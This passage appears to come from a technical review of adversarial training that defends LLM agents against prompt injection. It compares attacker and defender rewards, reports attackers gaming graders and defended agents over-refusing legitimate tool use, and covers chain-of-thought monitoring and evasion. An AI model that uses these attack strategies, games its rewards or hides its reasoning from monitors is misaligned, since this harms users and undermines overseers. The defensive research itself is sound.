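Training still reinforces the familiar attacks, but the new one's advantage is five times as large. If the fourth candidate had also succeeded with the familiar strategy, all four would have received the same attack reward, so it would not have affected their advantages. The familiar attacks would have had an advantage of −0.29 and the new one +0.87. PIPETTE therefore begins to discourage an old strategy once it works every time.

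*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared training runs using RL-Hammer with and without a dictionary-based reward. Held-out injections succeeded less often against the agent trained on attacks generated with the reward.

He et al. also used the explainability score to look for collapse in the earlier methods. For successive points in training, they built a dictionary from the attacks each method had found so far and measured how well it explained ChatInject, which none of the attackers had seen. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the average score levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped improving or fell after the first two dictionaries, even though the method was still finding successful attacks. PIPETTE's score later reached about 0.60.

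Training on the new collection also produced more robust agents. PIPETTE has its own method for training the agent, but for this comparison He and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning as before. With reinforcement learning, worst-case ASR on Qwen3-4B was 20% (8 of the 40 tasks), compared with 11 tasks for RL-Hammer's attacks and 19 for PISmith's. On Llama-3.1-8B it was 10%. With supervised fine-tuning, it was 2.5% on Qwen3-4B and 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. PIPETTE's attacks led to the lowest worst-case ASR in all four settings.

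Variety may not be the only reason. PIPETTE also compromised more training pairs than either rival (70.54% on Qwen3-4B), collected more attacks (8,299), and sampled tasks differently. At each step its attacker wrote six candidates for each of 12 task pairs, while RL-Hammer wrote 32 and PISmith 16 for each of four pairs. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE therefore made 3,000 visits to training pairs and the others made 1,000 each. He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in sampling and collection size, and say they have not shown that poor coverage of strategies is the only cause of the gap between attack success and robustness. Rerunning PIPETTE's attacker without the coverage reward, and changing nothing else, would test the reward's effect more directly.

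He and colleagues have also not checked the grader behind the explainability score against human judgement. This matters more because the attacker trains against that grader. If the grader scores unusual wording as a new strategy, the attacker can exploit the error, as RL-Hammer did with simpler measures of variety. The lower worst-case ASR is better evidence that the method works, since AgentDojo's code determines whether an attack succeeded. But that evidence comes from 40 task pairs and adaptive attacks run by a model with 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

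The attacker also trained only against the original agent, so it could not find weaknesses that appear only after the agent has been hardened. Finding those would require training the attacker again on the hardened agent.

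## Training attacker and agent against each other

An attacker trained only against the original agent, as PIPETTE's was, tends to exploit just that agent's easiest weaknesses. Suppose the email agent obeys 60% of injections that claim the summary is already finished, but only 10% of those that imitate its own reasoning. The attacker will mostly learn to write the first kind. Once the agent has trained on these attacks and ignores such claims, it is most vulnerable to imitations of its reasoning, which the training attacks barely cover. Hardening can also introduce weaknesses. For example, an agent that learns to distrust commands might rely more on plain statements of fact.

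Developers can address this by retraining the attacker as the agent improves. In alternating training, they freeze one model while the other learns, then swap. In simultaneous training, the same rollouts update both. If an injection gets the agent to forward the tax documents, the attacker's update makes that injection more likely and the agent's update makes the forwarding less likely.

*GPT-Red* reports that in OpenAI's runs of this kind, the attacker found a strategy, the agent learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. Crude attempts to override the system message appeared early in training, while "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the agent's own reasoning, appeared only later.

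### Rewards for both sides

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARLAS, which trains an attacker and a web-browsing agent at the same time. The agent's prompt contains an invented user's private details, such as a password, and a violation is any tool call that includes them. The attacker adds a new injection to the page at every step, for up to five steps.

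CoER, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also lets the attacker inject several times during one task. The attacker can revise an injection that the agent has just ignored, because it sees the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts. It does not see the agent's private reasoning. In AgentSafeEvo, the attacker writes the entire task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results. Its attacks include jailbreaks and misinformation as well as injections.

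The table gives the attacker's reward first and the agent's second.

| How the rollout ends | ARLAS | CoER | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| User task done, no violation | −1, +1 | 0.05, 1 | −2, 2 |
| User task unfinished, no violation | −1, −1 | 0.05, −0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Violation, user task unfinished | +1, −1 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Violation, user task done | Cannot occur | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

ARLAS stops a rollout as soon as the agent leaks something, so the last row cannot occur. Its agent reward is the gated reward rescaled to range from −1 to +1, and GRPO produces the same advantages for both versions. Both sides lose a point if the task is unfinished, so the attacker gains nothing by merely preventing the agent from finishing. One side's gain therefore doesn't always equal the other's loss, although Wang and colleagues call the game zero-sum.

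CoER's attacker reward also doesn't depend on the user task. A failed attack earns 0.05 if all its injections were in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

AgentSafeEvo is zero-sum. The agent attempts each task K times, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's average:

R_A = −(1/K) Σⱼ R_D(τⱼ)

Here τⱼ is the j-th rollout and R_D is the agent's reward for it. The table shows what the attacker receives if every rollout ends the same way. GRPO then compares each of the agent's rollouts with others on the same task, and separately compares each of the attacker's tasks with others generated from the same starting point.

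Training the attacker and agent against each other doesn't work if one side always wins, so all three methods first train the attacker on examples from larger models. ARLAS trains its agent this way too. With Gemma3 12B, a 2025 Google model, the attacker's initial training raised its ASR on the original agent from 2% to 16% before reinforcement learning.

### Tasks that no agent could complete

An attacker that earns a reward whenever the agent fails can succeed by making the task impossible. In AgentSafeEvo, for example, the attacker could write a request to summarise an inbox that none of the tools can open. The agent would do nothing unsafe and finish nothing, so both sides would earn 0. If the attacker instead writes an injection that hijacks 40% of the rollouts and leaves their summaries unwritten, while the other 60% finish safely, the agent averages 0.4 and the attacker earns −0.4.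 The impossible task earns the attacker more until the injection works more than half the time.

Wang and colleagues don't present their task weighting as a remedy for impossible tasks, but it should reduce the problem. They multiply both models' advantages on task i by

wᵢ = 1 + κ(σᵢ − σ̄) / max|σ − σ̄|

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the agent's rewards on that task, σ̄ is the average over the tasks from the same starting point, and κ sets the strength. Suppose there are four such tasks. The agent always completes two of them safely and never finishes the impossible third, while an injection in the fourth hijacks half the rollouts and leaves their user task undone. The attacker earns −2, −2, 0 and 0, for advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Only the fourth task produces mixed results, so with κ = 0.5 its weight is 1.5 and the others' is about 0.83. The genuine attack now has an advantage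 of +1.5 and the impossible task +0.83. Training prefers the attack but still reinforces the impossible task.

ARLAS and CoER limit the attacker's ability to do this. In ARLAS, the attacker can only add text to a page. Wang and colleagues also found that some web tasks were unsolvable from the start because the page descriptions lacked necessary information, so they trained only on tasks that a larger model completed more than 20% of the time. CoER's attacker fills a marked gap in a tool result and leaves the rest intact. Every CoER task has a reference solution that is both safe and complete.

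*AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents inside a model that simulates web pages. The attacker gets a reward only if the agent succeeds at a task in a clean run, without the injection, and fails with it. This rules out tasks that were impossible before the attack, provided the judge was right about the clean run. But the attacker can still get the reward by making the agent fail the task without causing any unauthorised action.

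OpenAI gives an attacker no reward for an invalid attack, but its attackers still found loopholes. In one direct prompt injection task, a rule forbade emojis and symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading code treated Chinese characters as forbidden symbols, so an agent that answered correctly would fail. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

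### Cycling and forgetting

Two models that train only against each other's latest versions can end up repeating the same strategies. Suppose the attacker relies on forged user messages until the agent learns to ignore them, then switches to false claims that the task is finished. While the agent learns to resist those claims, it doesn't train against forged messages and may lose its resistance to them. The attacker can then switch back to forged messages. Each model may keep beating its current opponent without the agent becoming safer overall.

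ARLAS guards against this by keeping every version of the attacker. For each rollout used to train the agent, it picks one of them uniformly at random to face the newest agent. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, because it would learn little from beating an outdated one. One drawback is that the agent faces the newest attacker less often as training goes on. By the fifteenth iteration, that attacker appears in only one rollout in 15.

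CoER instead trains the agent on a fixed mix of attacked rollouts, of which about 53% use the current attacker, 33% a past attacker and 13% fixed templates. It also keeps past agents to train the attacker against, so that the attacker is exposed to different ways of handling the same task. CoER uses up to four past versions of each model at a time and favours those that have earned high rewards.

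*AdvSim2Real* stores old injections rather than old attackers and replays them against the current agent. This is simpler, but a stored injection cannot adapt to a new page or a new agent. Yang and colleagues use a search instead of a trained attacker. The search starts a tree of attacks for each training task and creates new attacks by combining and altering existing ones.

The evidence that training against past opponents helps is reasonably good for ARLAS and weak for CoER. In ARLAS, agents trained against all past attackers had an average ASR of 12% across the attackers tested, compared with 15% for agents trained against only the latest one. Against the strongest attacker, the figures were 34% and 41%. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of CoER on 1,187 attacked tasks. ASR was 28.5% with no past opponents, 28.0% with past attackers only, 27.5% with past agents only and 26.4%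 with both. Using both rather than neither therefore changed the outcome by only 25 tasks, and each version was trained only once.

AgentSafeEvo keeps no past opponents. To check for forgetting, Wang and colleagues tested agents from several stages of training against attackers from several stages. They found that later agents resisted every attacker better, including the early ones. This kind of training therefore risks cycling but does not always cause it, at least in a run of this length.

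The attacker can also become too specialised. OpenAI found that an attacker facing a single agent often settled on a narrow class of strategies. When it faced many agents, especially ones that resisted different attacks well, it learned to probe each for its particular weakness. In one test, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then took the attacks that had beaten each model and replayed them against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular models.

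Wang and colleagues also report that ARLAS's attacks became more varied during training, measured by the distance between their embeddings. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because RL-Hammer's attacker had raised that kind of score by adding irrelevant questions to the same injection.

### What the agents gained

The next table shows ASR before and after training, first against a strong attacker from the same training process and then on AgentDojo. CoER appears twice because it adds a round of supervised fine-tuning after the two models have trained against each other.

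| Method | Agent | ASR against trained attacker | ASR on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARLAS | Gemma3 12B | 55% → 37% | 6.3% → 5.4% |
| ARLAS | Qwen3 14B | 12% → 17% | 1.6% → 1.4% |
| AgentSafeEvo | Qwen3-8B | 92.6% → 49.8% | 22.2% → 6.2% |
| CoER, before fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-9B | 41.3% → 25.8% | 13.3% → 5.2% |
| CoER, after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-9B | 41.3% → 0.2% | 13.3% → 2.2% |

The methods in the table can't be ranked because their attackers and tasks differ too much. But the table shows that an agent with a low ASR on AgentDojo can still have serious weaknesses. AgentSafeEvo's agent has an ASR of 6.2% on AgentDojo but about 50% against its own final attacker, although that attacker controls the whole task and has more ways to cause harm.

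The figures also show why developers should test each agent against attackers from several stages of training. In the Gemma run, the original attacker beat the original agent 2% of the time, and the final attacker beat the final agent 37% of the time. The agent had improved, since the final attacker would have beaten the original agent 55% of the time, but the attacker had improved faster. A developer who watched only the current pair would see ASR rise and might conclude that training was making the agent worse.

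The Gemma agent also became more useful. Without attacks, it completed 56% of unseen web tasks, up from 38%, although imitating the larger model had already raised that to 50%. Against the final attacker, it completed 33%, up from 15%.

ARLAS did not make Qwen3 14B more secure. The final attacker succeeded in 12% of runs against the original agent and 17% against the trained agent. Wang and colleagues point out that this model was already hard to attack, which may have left the agent with few failures to learn from. The trained agent still completed more tasks against that attacker, 38% compared with 30% for the original.

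Agents trained with AgentSafeEvo and CoER also became more useful under attack. On AgentDojo, AgentSafeEvo raised utility under attack from 53.6% to 66.5%. CoER's agent safely completed 39.6% of attacked tasks before training, 54.8% after training against the attacker and 76.2% after fine-tuning. On clean tasks, its completion rate rose from 77.9% to 80.5%.

### How much the moving attacker contributes

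Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to keep learning by comparing AgentSafeEvo with a version whose attacker stopped training before the agent started. This attacker still wrote new tasks while the agent trained.

| Benchmark | Original Qwen3-8B | Fixed attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, ASR | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MCP Security Bench, ASR | 60.4% | 38.6% | 31.3% |
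| Agent-SafetyBench, ASR | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |

On AgentDojo, the only one of the four benchmarks devoted to prompt injection, training against the fixed attacker produced nearly all of the improvement. Updating the attacker mattered much more on AgentHarm, which measures whether agents comply with harmful requests, and on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers unsafe behaviour more broadly. The result on MCP Security Bench, which tests attacks through tool names, parameters and responses, falls in between.

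The comparison also changes two things at once, because the fixed-attacker version has no task weighting. With a learning attacker and no weighting, ASR was 22.9% on Agent-SafetyBench and 32.9% on MCP Security Bench. Most of the gain over the fixed attacker therefore came from letting the attacker learn. Weighting only the attacker's updates reduced ASR further, to 14.1% and 28.5%, but accuracy on ALFWorld, which tests planning without attacks, was 29.1% instead of 43.7%.

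OpenAI ran a similar comparison on direct prompt injections, using a small GPT-5-series model as the agent. The three attackers were a prompted model with fixed weights, the same model with the ability to test its injections on the agent, and a model that learned during training. The agent that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks held out from training.

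CoER's results depend heavily on its final fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempt the training tasks while attackers saved from the earlier stage tried to hijack them. They kept only the rollouts that ended in safe completion, added some without attacks, and trained the agent to imitate the resulting 5,760 examples. To separate the effects of the two stages, they varied both the starting agent and the attacks on the stronger models.

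| Starting agent | Attacks on the stronger models | ASR | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| Original | From trained attackers | 6.0% | 67.0% |
| Trained against the attacker | Fixed | 9.0% | 65.0% |
| Trained against the attacker | From trained attackers | 0.3% | 75.4% |

The first row involves no training against a learning attacker, yet its ASR is well below the 25.8% that CoER reached before fine-tuning. Good examples from stronger models therefore helped this agent more than training against the attacker did. That training still helped by producing a better starting agent and attackers that elicited more useful examples.

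The 0.2% in the main results comes from a test against an attacker trained in the same process, and the agent was fine-tuned on examples of resisting similar attackers. Zhang and colleagues also tried several harder tests. When saved attackers had eight attempts at each task, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases. When they resumed training an attacker against the finished agent, the attacker's success rate peaked at 0.6%. Both tests used attackers built on the agent's own base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these could miss weaknesses a different kind of attacker would find.

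In the test on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks on long tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote the injections, and the types of attack goal were absent from training. The attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 15.8% after CoER's agent trained against the attacker, and fine-tuning reduced it to 14.1%. Much of what the agent learned from the examples seems to have been specific to the attackers it encountered in training.

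### What developers disclose

In December 2025, OpenAI described the loop it uses for its Atlas browser agent. While reasoning about an attack, the attacker can test an injection on a simulation of the agent and use the agent's reasoning and actions to revise it. The attacker can repeat this several times before submitting a final version.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because these attacks rarely succeed, and any success comes late. The attacker can steer an agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps, and one missed step may ruin the attempt. OpenAI then trains updated agents against its best attacker, focusing on attacks that currently work. It had already released one agent trained this way to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and can add techniques seen in real attacks to this process.

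The December account does not give the attacker's or the agent's reward, the number of rounds, or the attack success rate before and after retraining. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agent's reward distinguishes between refusing a task and obeying the attacker, or how much the training loop improved security.

OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-Red in July 2026. GPT-Red starts from GPT-5.5 and trains against a population of other models, using about as much computation as a recent GPT-5 model's reinforcement learning. During each rollout, it can test injections on its opponent before submitting one. OpenAI discards the test runs, inserts the final injection and resumes the opponent from the point of insertion. It rewards GPT-Red for a valid attack that achieves its goal, and the opponent for resisting the attack and completing its original task. OpenAI says the two rewards are typically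 asymmetric but gives no numbers.

Most of the information here about other developers' methods comes from their competitors and colleagues. *GPT-Red* cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training with reinforcement learning. The paper says such training rewards models for resisting attacks from human testers, prompted models or real incidents. This describes common practice, so it doesn't establish which of these sources Anthropic uses or how Anthropic calculates the reward.

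The ARLAS paper, most of whose authors worked at Google, describes a method from an earlier paper on defending Gemini. One language model writes injections, a second suggests how to revise those that fail, and an evolutionary search keeps improving them, all without changing either model's weights. Wang and colleagues built their own version as a baseline and used it to train Gemma with reinforcement learning. The trained model's average attack success rate was 15%, compared with 12% for ARLAS and 19% for the original model. The baseline used ARLAS's reward, so it is not evidence of how Google rewards Gemini.

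OpenAI said in its announcement of GPT-Red that the attacker had finished training before it generated injections for GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 did not train against an attacker that was learning from it. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each model since GPT-5.2 (according to the paper) or GPT-5.3 (according to the announcement), and it plans to train stronger attackers against its newer models. In effect, OpenAI alternates between training the attacker and training the agent from one release to the next, so a weakness that hardening introduces into one model may remain until OpenAI trains the next attacker.

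## Keeping the agent useful

Training an agent on attacks can make it worse at ordinary work. When He and colleagues trained two agents on three attack collections, benign utility fell in all twelve runs, whether they used reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B completed 39 of AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks before training and 15 after.

### One score for a long rollout

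One likely cause is that GRPO applies a single score to every step of a rollout. When an injection hijacks the email agent, the update discourages even its first step, fetching the messages. Over many rollouts this error mostly cancels out, because successful rollouts also begin with that step.

The error does not cancel for behaviour that is more common in failures than in successes. In every hijacked rollout, the agent acts on an instruction in a tool result, but writing a summary never requires this. Training can therefore make the agent reluctant to act on anything a tool result suggests, even when the user's task requires it.

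The gated reward never directly reinforces refusal, but if training makes the agent less likely to act on tool results, it may stop or ask the user instead. He et al. have not shown that the single score is the main reason for the lost utility.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in agents trained without reinforcement learning. In one test, a user asked for a password change and told the agent to finish the job without further help. The change required a verification code, which the agent could get through its tools. The undefended agent retrieved the code and changed the password, but the defended one stopped and asked the user for the code.

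Dhouib and colleagues attribute over-refusal to an imbalance in the training signal. Defensive training consistently discourages agents from following injected directions, but does much less to encourage them to follow legitimate guidance from the same tools. If they are right, more precise rewards will not prevent over-refusal unless the training tasks also include tool results that the agent should act on.

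### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

For supervised fine-tuning, He and colleagues recorded the undefended agent completing tasks without an attack. They then inserted injections into the recorded tool results and trained the agent to reproduce its original actions. They also trained it on clean recordings to protect its ordinary behaviour. The table compares the results with those of reinforcement learning on the same attacks.

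| Agent | Attacks from | Benign utility before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 61.86% | 54.64% | 49.48% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 61.86% | 60.82% | 53.61% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 61.86% | 59.79% | 58.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 40.21% | 29.90% | 15.46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 40.21% | 25.77% | 16.49% |
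| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 40.21% | 35.05% | 29.90% |

Reinforcement learning preserved more benign utility than supervised fine-tuning in all six comparisons. With PIPETTE's attacks, however, supervised fine-tuning produced more secure agents. Its worst-case ASR was 2.5% on Qwen and 5% on Llama, compared with 20% and 10% for reinforcement learning.

On Qwen, supervised fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks prevented seven more attacks out of 40, and the agent failed only one more clean task out of 97, which looks like a good tradeoff. On Llama, it prevented two more attacks, and the agent failed five more clean tasks. These results don't support a general preference for either method.

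The choice of training attacks also affected how many clean tasks the agents completed. With supervised fine-tuning, Qwen completed nine more clean tasks when trained on PIPETTE's attacks instead of RL-Hammer's, and Llama completed 14 more. These gains were larger than those from switching from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning with PIPETTE's attacks.

Supervised fine-tuning may be more secure here because it specifies a target for every token of every example, whereas GRPO provides no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are identical. He and colleagues attribute the lower utility of supervised fine-tuning to the lack of feedback when the agent departs from a recording, for example by abandoning a task because a harmless tool result contains a command.

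### Rewarding checks on each action

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, an earlier paper by the four researchers behind PIPETTE, introduced a method called RETA. An attacker can reword an injection endlessly but cannot change the user's request. RETA therefore trains the agent to compare its planned actions with that request. A language-model judge reads the agent's reasoning at each step and checks two things:

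1. The reasoning identifies anything in the latest tool result that tries to redirect the agent.
2. The planned tool calls follow from the user's task alone, and not from instructions in tool results.

Each check is worth half a point, and the reasoning reward is the average score over all steps. For the attacked inbox, the agent could earn full marks by noting that one message contains a request for tax documents, that the user asked only for a summary, and that it should therefore write the summary next.

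An untrained agent rarely writes such checks, so RETA starts with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers took rollouts in which the agent had completed both the user task and the injection task. They prompted the original model to rewrite each as a safe example that kept the user's task, dropped the attacker's and included both checks. They then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for avoiding the injection task, completing the user task and writing good reasoning.

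The separate security reward can favour refusal. Suppose a group contains one safe completion, one refusal, and two hijacked rollouts that leave the user task undone. If security and completion have equal weight and RETA normalises them separately, the refusal has an advantage of +0.42 before any reward for reasoning. Under the gated reward, its advantage would be −0.58.

Some of RETA's agents were too cautious. In the failures the researchers examined, agents treated data from tools as unusable even when the user's task required it, dropped necessary details, or stopped early. The second check may have contributed. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the amount appears only in the file, so the agent cannot derive the payment from the request alone.

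PIPETTE uses the gated reward, with the reasoning reward at half its weight, and changes the check to test whether each planned call serves a goal the user has authorised. Tool results can supply data for that goal but cannot authorise a new one, so the bill can determine the amount to pay, but a note in it cannot add a second payment.

Reasoning can help even when training doesn't reward it. The RETA paper compared supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on examples with and without reasoning checks. With the checks, the attack success rate on unseen static attacks was 4.19%, compared with 19.6% without them, and benign utility was 54.6%, compared with 49.5%. The paper lists the same attack success rate and utility under attack for a differently trained agent, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

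### Scoring individual tokens

PIPETTE also gives each token its own reward. He and colleagues reason that even an undefended agent could often finish the task safely if someone pointed out the injection and told it to ignore the text. Users can't do this in advance, but during training the developer knows exactly where the injection is.

The method works as follows.

1. The agent acts normally, with the injection in its context and no warning.
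2. The software adds a prefix that quotes the injection and directs the agent to ignore it. It then calculates how probable each token of the agent's action would have been after this prefix.
3. It repeats the calculation with a matching prefix that directs the agent to follow the injection.
4. It compares the two probabilities.

For token yⱼ, the reward is

r_tok(yⱼ) = log [π(yⱼ | H′, z⁺, y₍<ⱼ₎) / π(yⱼ | H′, z⁻, y₍<ⱼ₎)]

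where π is the agent, H′ is the context containing the injection, z⁺ is the prefix telling the agent to ignore it, z⁻ is the prefix telling the agent to follow it, and y₍<ⱼ₎ contains the earlier tokens of the action. The reward is positive if the token is more likely when the agent is ignoring the injection, and negative if it is more likely when the agent is obeying.

Using a single prefix could reward changes unrelated to the attack. For example, adding text at the start of the agent's reasoning might make the agent more likely to stop reasoning early. Both prefixes quote the injection in the same format, so the ratio should largely cancel such effects.

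PIPETTE adds the result to the advantage of the whole rollout:

A(yⱼ) = A_rollout + 0.1 × clip(r_tok(yⱼ) − b, −2, 2)

Here b is the average token reward in the batch. Clip limits the value to between −2 and 2, so the token term can change the advantage by at most 0.2. The term is zero on clean tasks and before the injection enters the context.

Suppose the agent searches for tax documents, the rollout has an advantage of −0.58, and b is 0. The token "tax" has a 2% probability after the prefix that tells the agent to ignore the injection and a 60% probability after the other prefix. The log ratio is −3.4, which PIPETTE clips to −2, so the token's advantage falls to −0.78. If an earlier token that helped with the summary has probabilities of 50% and 5% after the same two prefixes, its advantage rises to −0.38. Training still discourages the useful token, but less than the harmful one. The token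 term also provides a signal when every rollout in a group has the same overall reward.

The method may do less to correct an agent that stops. Both prefixes contain instructions to act, so stopping could be unlikely after either, and the ratio would then be close to 1. The method would still help indirectly by protecting the useful steps in failed rollouts.

He et al. added the components one at a time on Qwen3-4B. They measured attack success rate (ASR) and utility under attack on 420 tasks containing ChatInject, an attack that forges chat formatting.

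| Training | ASR | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Gated reward only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| Gated reward and reasoning checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| Gated reward, reasoning checks and token reward | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The reasoning checks helped the agent complete 48 more tasks under attack, but only one more clean task. The token reward helped it complete four more clean tasks and five more attacked ones, and prevented four more attacks from succeeding. These last gains are small enough that another training run might not reproduce them.

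Results on other models support the more modest claim that PIPETTE preserves benign utility. With the full method, Llama-3.1-8B completed one more clean task than before, and Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B each completed one fewer. The written checks added little computation. Qwen3-4B's token use changed by −28% to +16%, depending on the workspace.

### The dispute over grading reasoning

A reward for good reasoning might teach the agent to write reassuring text without changing what it does. The next table shows an invented group of four rollouts, with PIPETTE's weights and without the token reward.

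| Rollout | Gated reward | Reasoning reward | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task safely, with good reasoning | 1 | 1 | +2.02 |
| Refuses, with good reasoning | 0 | 1 | −0.29 |
| Obeys the attacker, with reasoning the judge accepts | 0 | 1 | −0.29 |
| Obeys the attacker, with no checks | 0 | 0 | −1.44 |

Training discourages both hijacked rollouts, but it discourages the one with convincing reasoning much less. An agent that cannot yet resist an attack can still improve its score by describing its actions better.

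The RETA researchers found agents that called an injection untrusted and then followed its instructions. They point out that the security reward covers only the completed rollout, so no reward checks whether each action follows from the reasoning before it. The paper doesn't report how often agents contradicted their own reasoning this way or whether the reasoning reward made it more common. The researchers suggest rewarding each step according to whether the tool call agrees with the user's task and the agent's preceding judgement.

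In PIPETTE's ablation, adding the reasoning reward and supervised examples of good reasoning led to fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks, as measured by AgentDojo's code. This is evidence that the reasoning affects behaviour. But He and colleagues added the reward and the examples together, so the examples alone may have produced the improvement. Keeping the examples and removing the reward would show whether grading the reasoning is necessary.

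Grading can also make an agent harder to supervise. Developers often monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may stop writing it without changing its behaviour. In an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, OpenAI gives this as its reason for avoiding penalties on misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning.

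RETA and PIPETTE reward useful checks and do not try to detect and punish bad intentions. But GRPO compares rollouts, so reasoning that omits the checks still gets a lower advantage. PIPETTE's token reward raises a similar concern because it applies to the reasoning as well as the tool calls.

Some evidence suggests that limited grading of a model's reasoning does little damage. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training some released models. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. However, the finding concerns limited, accidental grading, while PIPETTE deliberately grades the reasoning throughout reinforcement learning.

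OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of its frontier models did not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* finds it reassuring that models have little control over their reasoning, because this makes it harder for them to deceive a monitor. Neither result shows what happens when training specifically rewards a certain kind of reasoning.

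TNW (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI calls this an open research priority. TNW does not attribute the change to graded reasoning, so the case doesn't settle the dispute, but it does make relying on readable reasoning look riskier. For now, a cautious developer could teach the checks through examples and base the reward only on what the agent does.

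### Training without a reward

Several methods train the defended model to behave with an injection present as the undefended model behaves without one, so they don't need to grade rollouts.

**Meta-SecAlign** trains on pairs of better and worse responses. *SecPO* describes how its developers built the pairs from ordinary instruction data. They inserted one example's instruction into another example's data, using a fixed template. The better response is the undefended model's answer to the original request, and the worse response is its answer to the inserted one. Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

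−log σ(m), where m = β[log (π(y⁺|x′) / π₀(y⁺|x′)) − log (π(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x′))]

Here x′ is the input with the injection, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse responses, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the undefended model. The function σ converts m into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to π₀. Unlike reinforcement learning, this method needs no simulated workspace or grader, and every pair contrasts obeying the injection with ignoring it. But the agent gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes during a long task.

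**SecPO** modifies DPO, which keeps the model close to π₀(y|x′), the undefended model's behaviour on injected inputs. The defence should remove that behaviour, so SecPO uses π₀(y|x) instead for both responses, where x is the same input without the injection. For each example, the update points in the same direction as DPO's, but SecPO makes it larger where the injection had more influence on the undefended model.

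Suppose an injection shifts the undefended model towards the worse response by 2 on the scale of m. At the start of training, SecPO's update for this example is about 1.8 times as large as DPO's. When DPO's m reaches 3, SecPO's update is about 5.7 times as large, because DPO treats the example as nearly learned. *SecPO* reports no noticeable loss of utility on nine benchmarks after combining this objective with adversarial training. However, its definition of prompt injection excludes cases where the agent should follow instructions in the data, such as a checkout page that tells it to log in.

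**SecOPD** uses on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's token probabilities on the student's own output. The student responds with the injection present, while the teacher sees the same context without it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. As in reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own attempts, but it gets guidance on every token. *SecOPD* reports utility within a few percentage points of the undefended model's. He and colleagues measured a larger loss on AgentDojo, where SecOPD's version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 82 clean tasks, compared with 91 for the undefended model.

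**RAISED** uses a frozen copy of the agent as the teacher and also has it create the training tasks. The copy writes small simulated workspaces, solves tasks in them and then writes injections for the tool results. Many of the tasks require the agent to act on legitimate guidance from a tool, which addresses the imbalance that Dhouib and colleagues identified. At each token position i, training minimises

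KL(qᵢ ‖ π(· | hᵢ′))

where qᵢ is the teacher's probability distribution for the next token in the clean context, and hᵢ′ is the student's context, either clean or with an injection. KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are.

Matching the teacher's whole distribution preserves more of the original behaviour than copying a single answer. If the teacher gives two reasonable tool calls probabilities of 60% and 40%, supervised fine-tuning on a recording of one call pushes that call's probability towards 100%. RAISED trains the model to match both of the teacher's probabilities. Dhouib and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far training moved Gemma-4-12B from its original answers to 500 ordinary questions. Supervised fine-tuning moved it 44 times as far as RAISED's objective did, and DPO moved it 29 times as far. They did not show that this drift causes the loss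 of utility.

Unlike reinforcement learning, RAISED gives the student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the examples follow the teacher's actions. It also preserves any mistakes the teacher makes on clean tasks.

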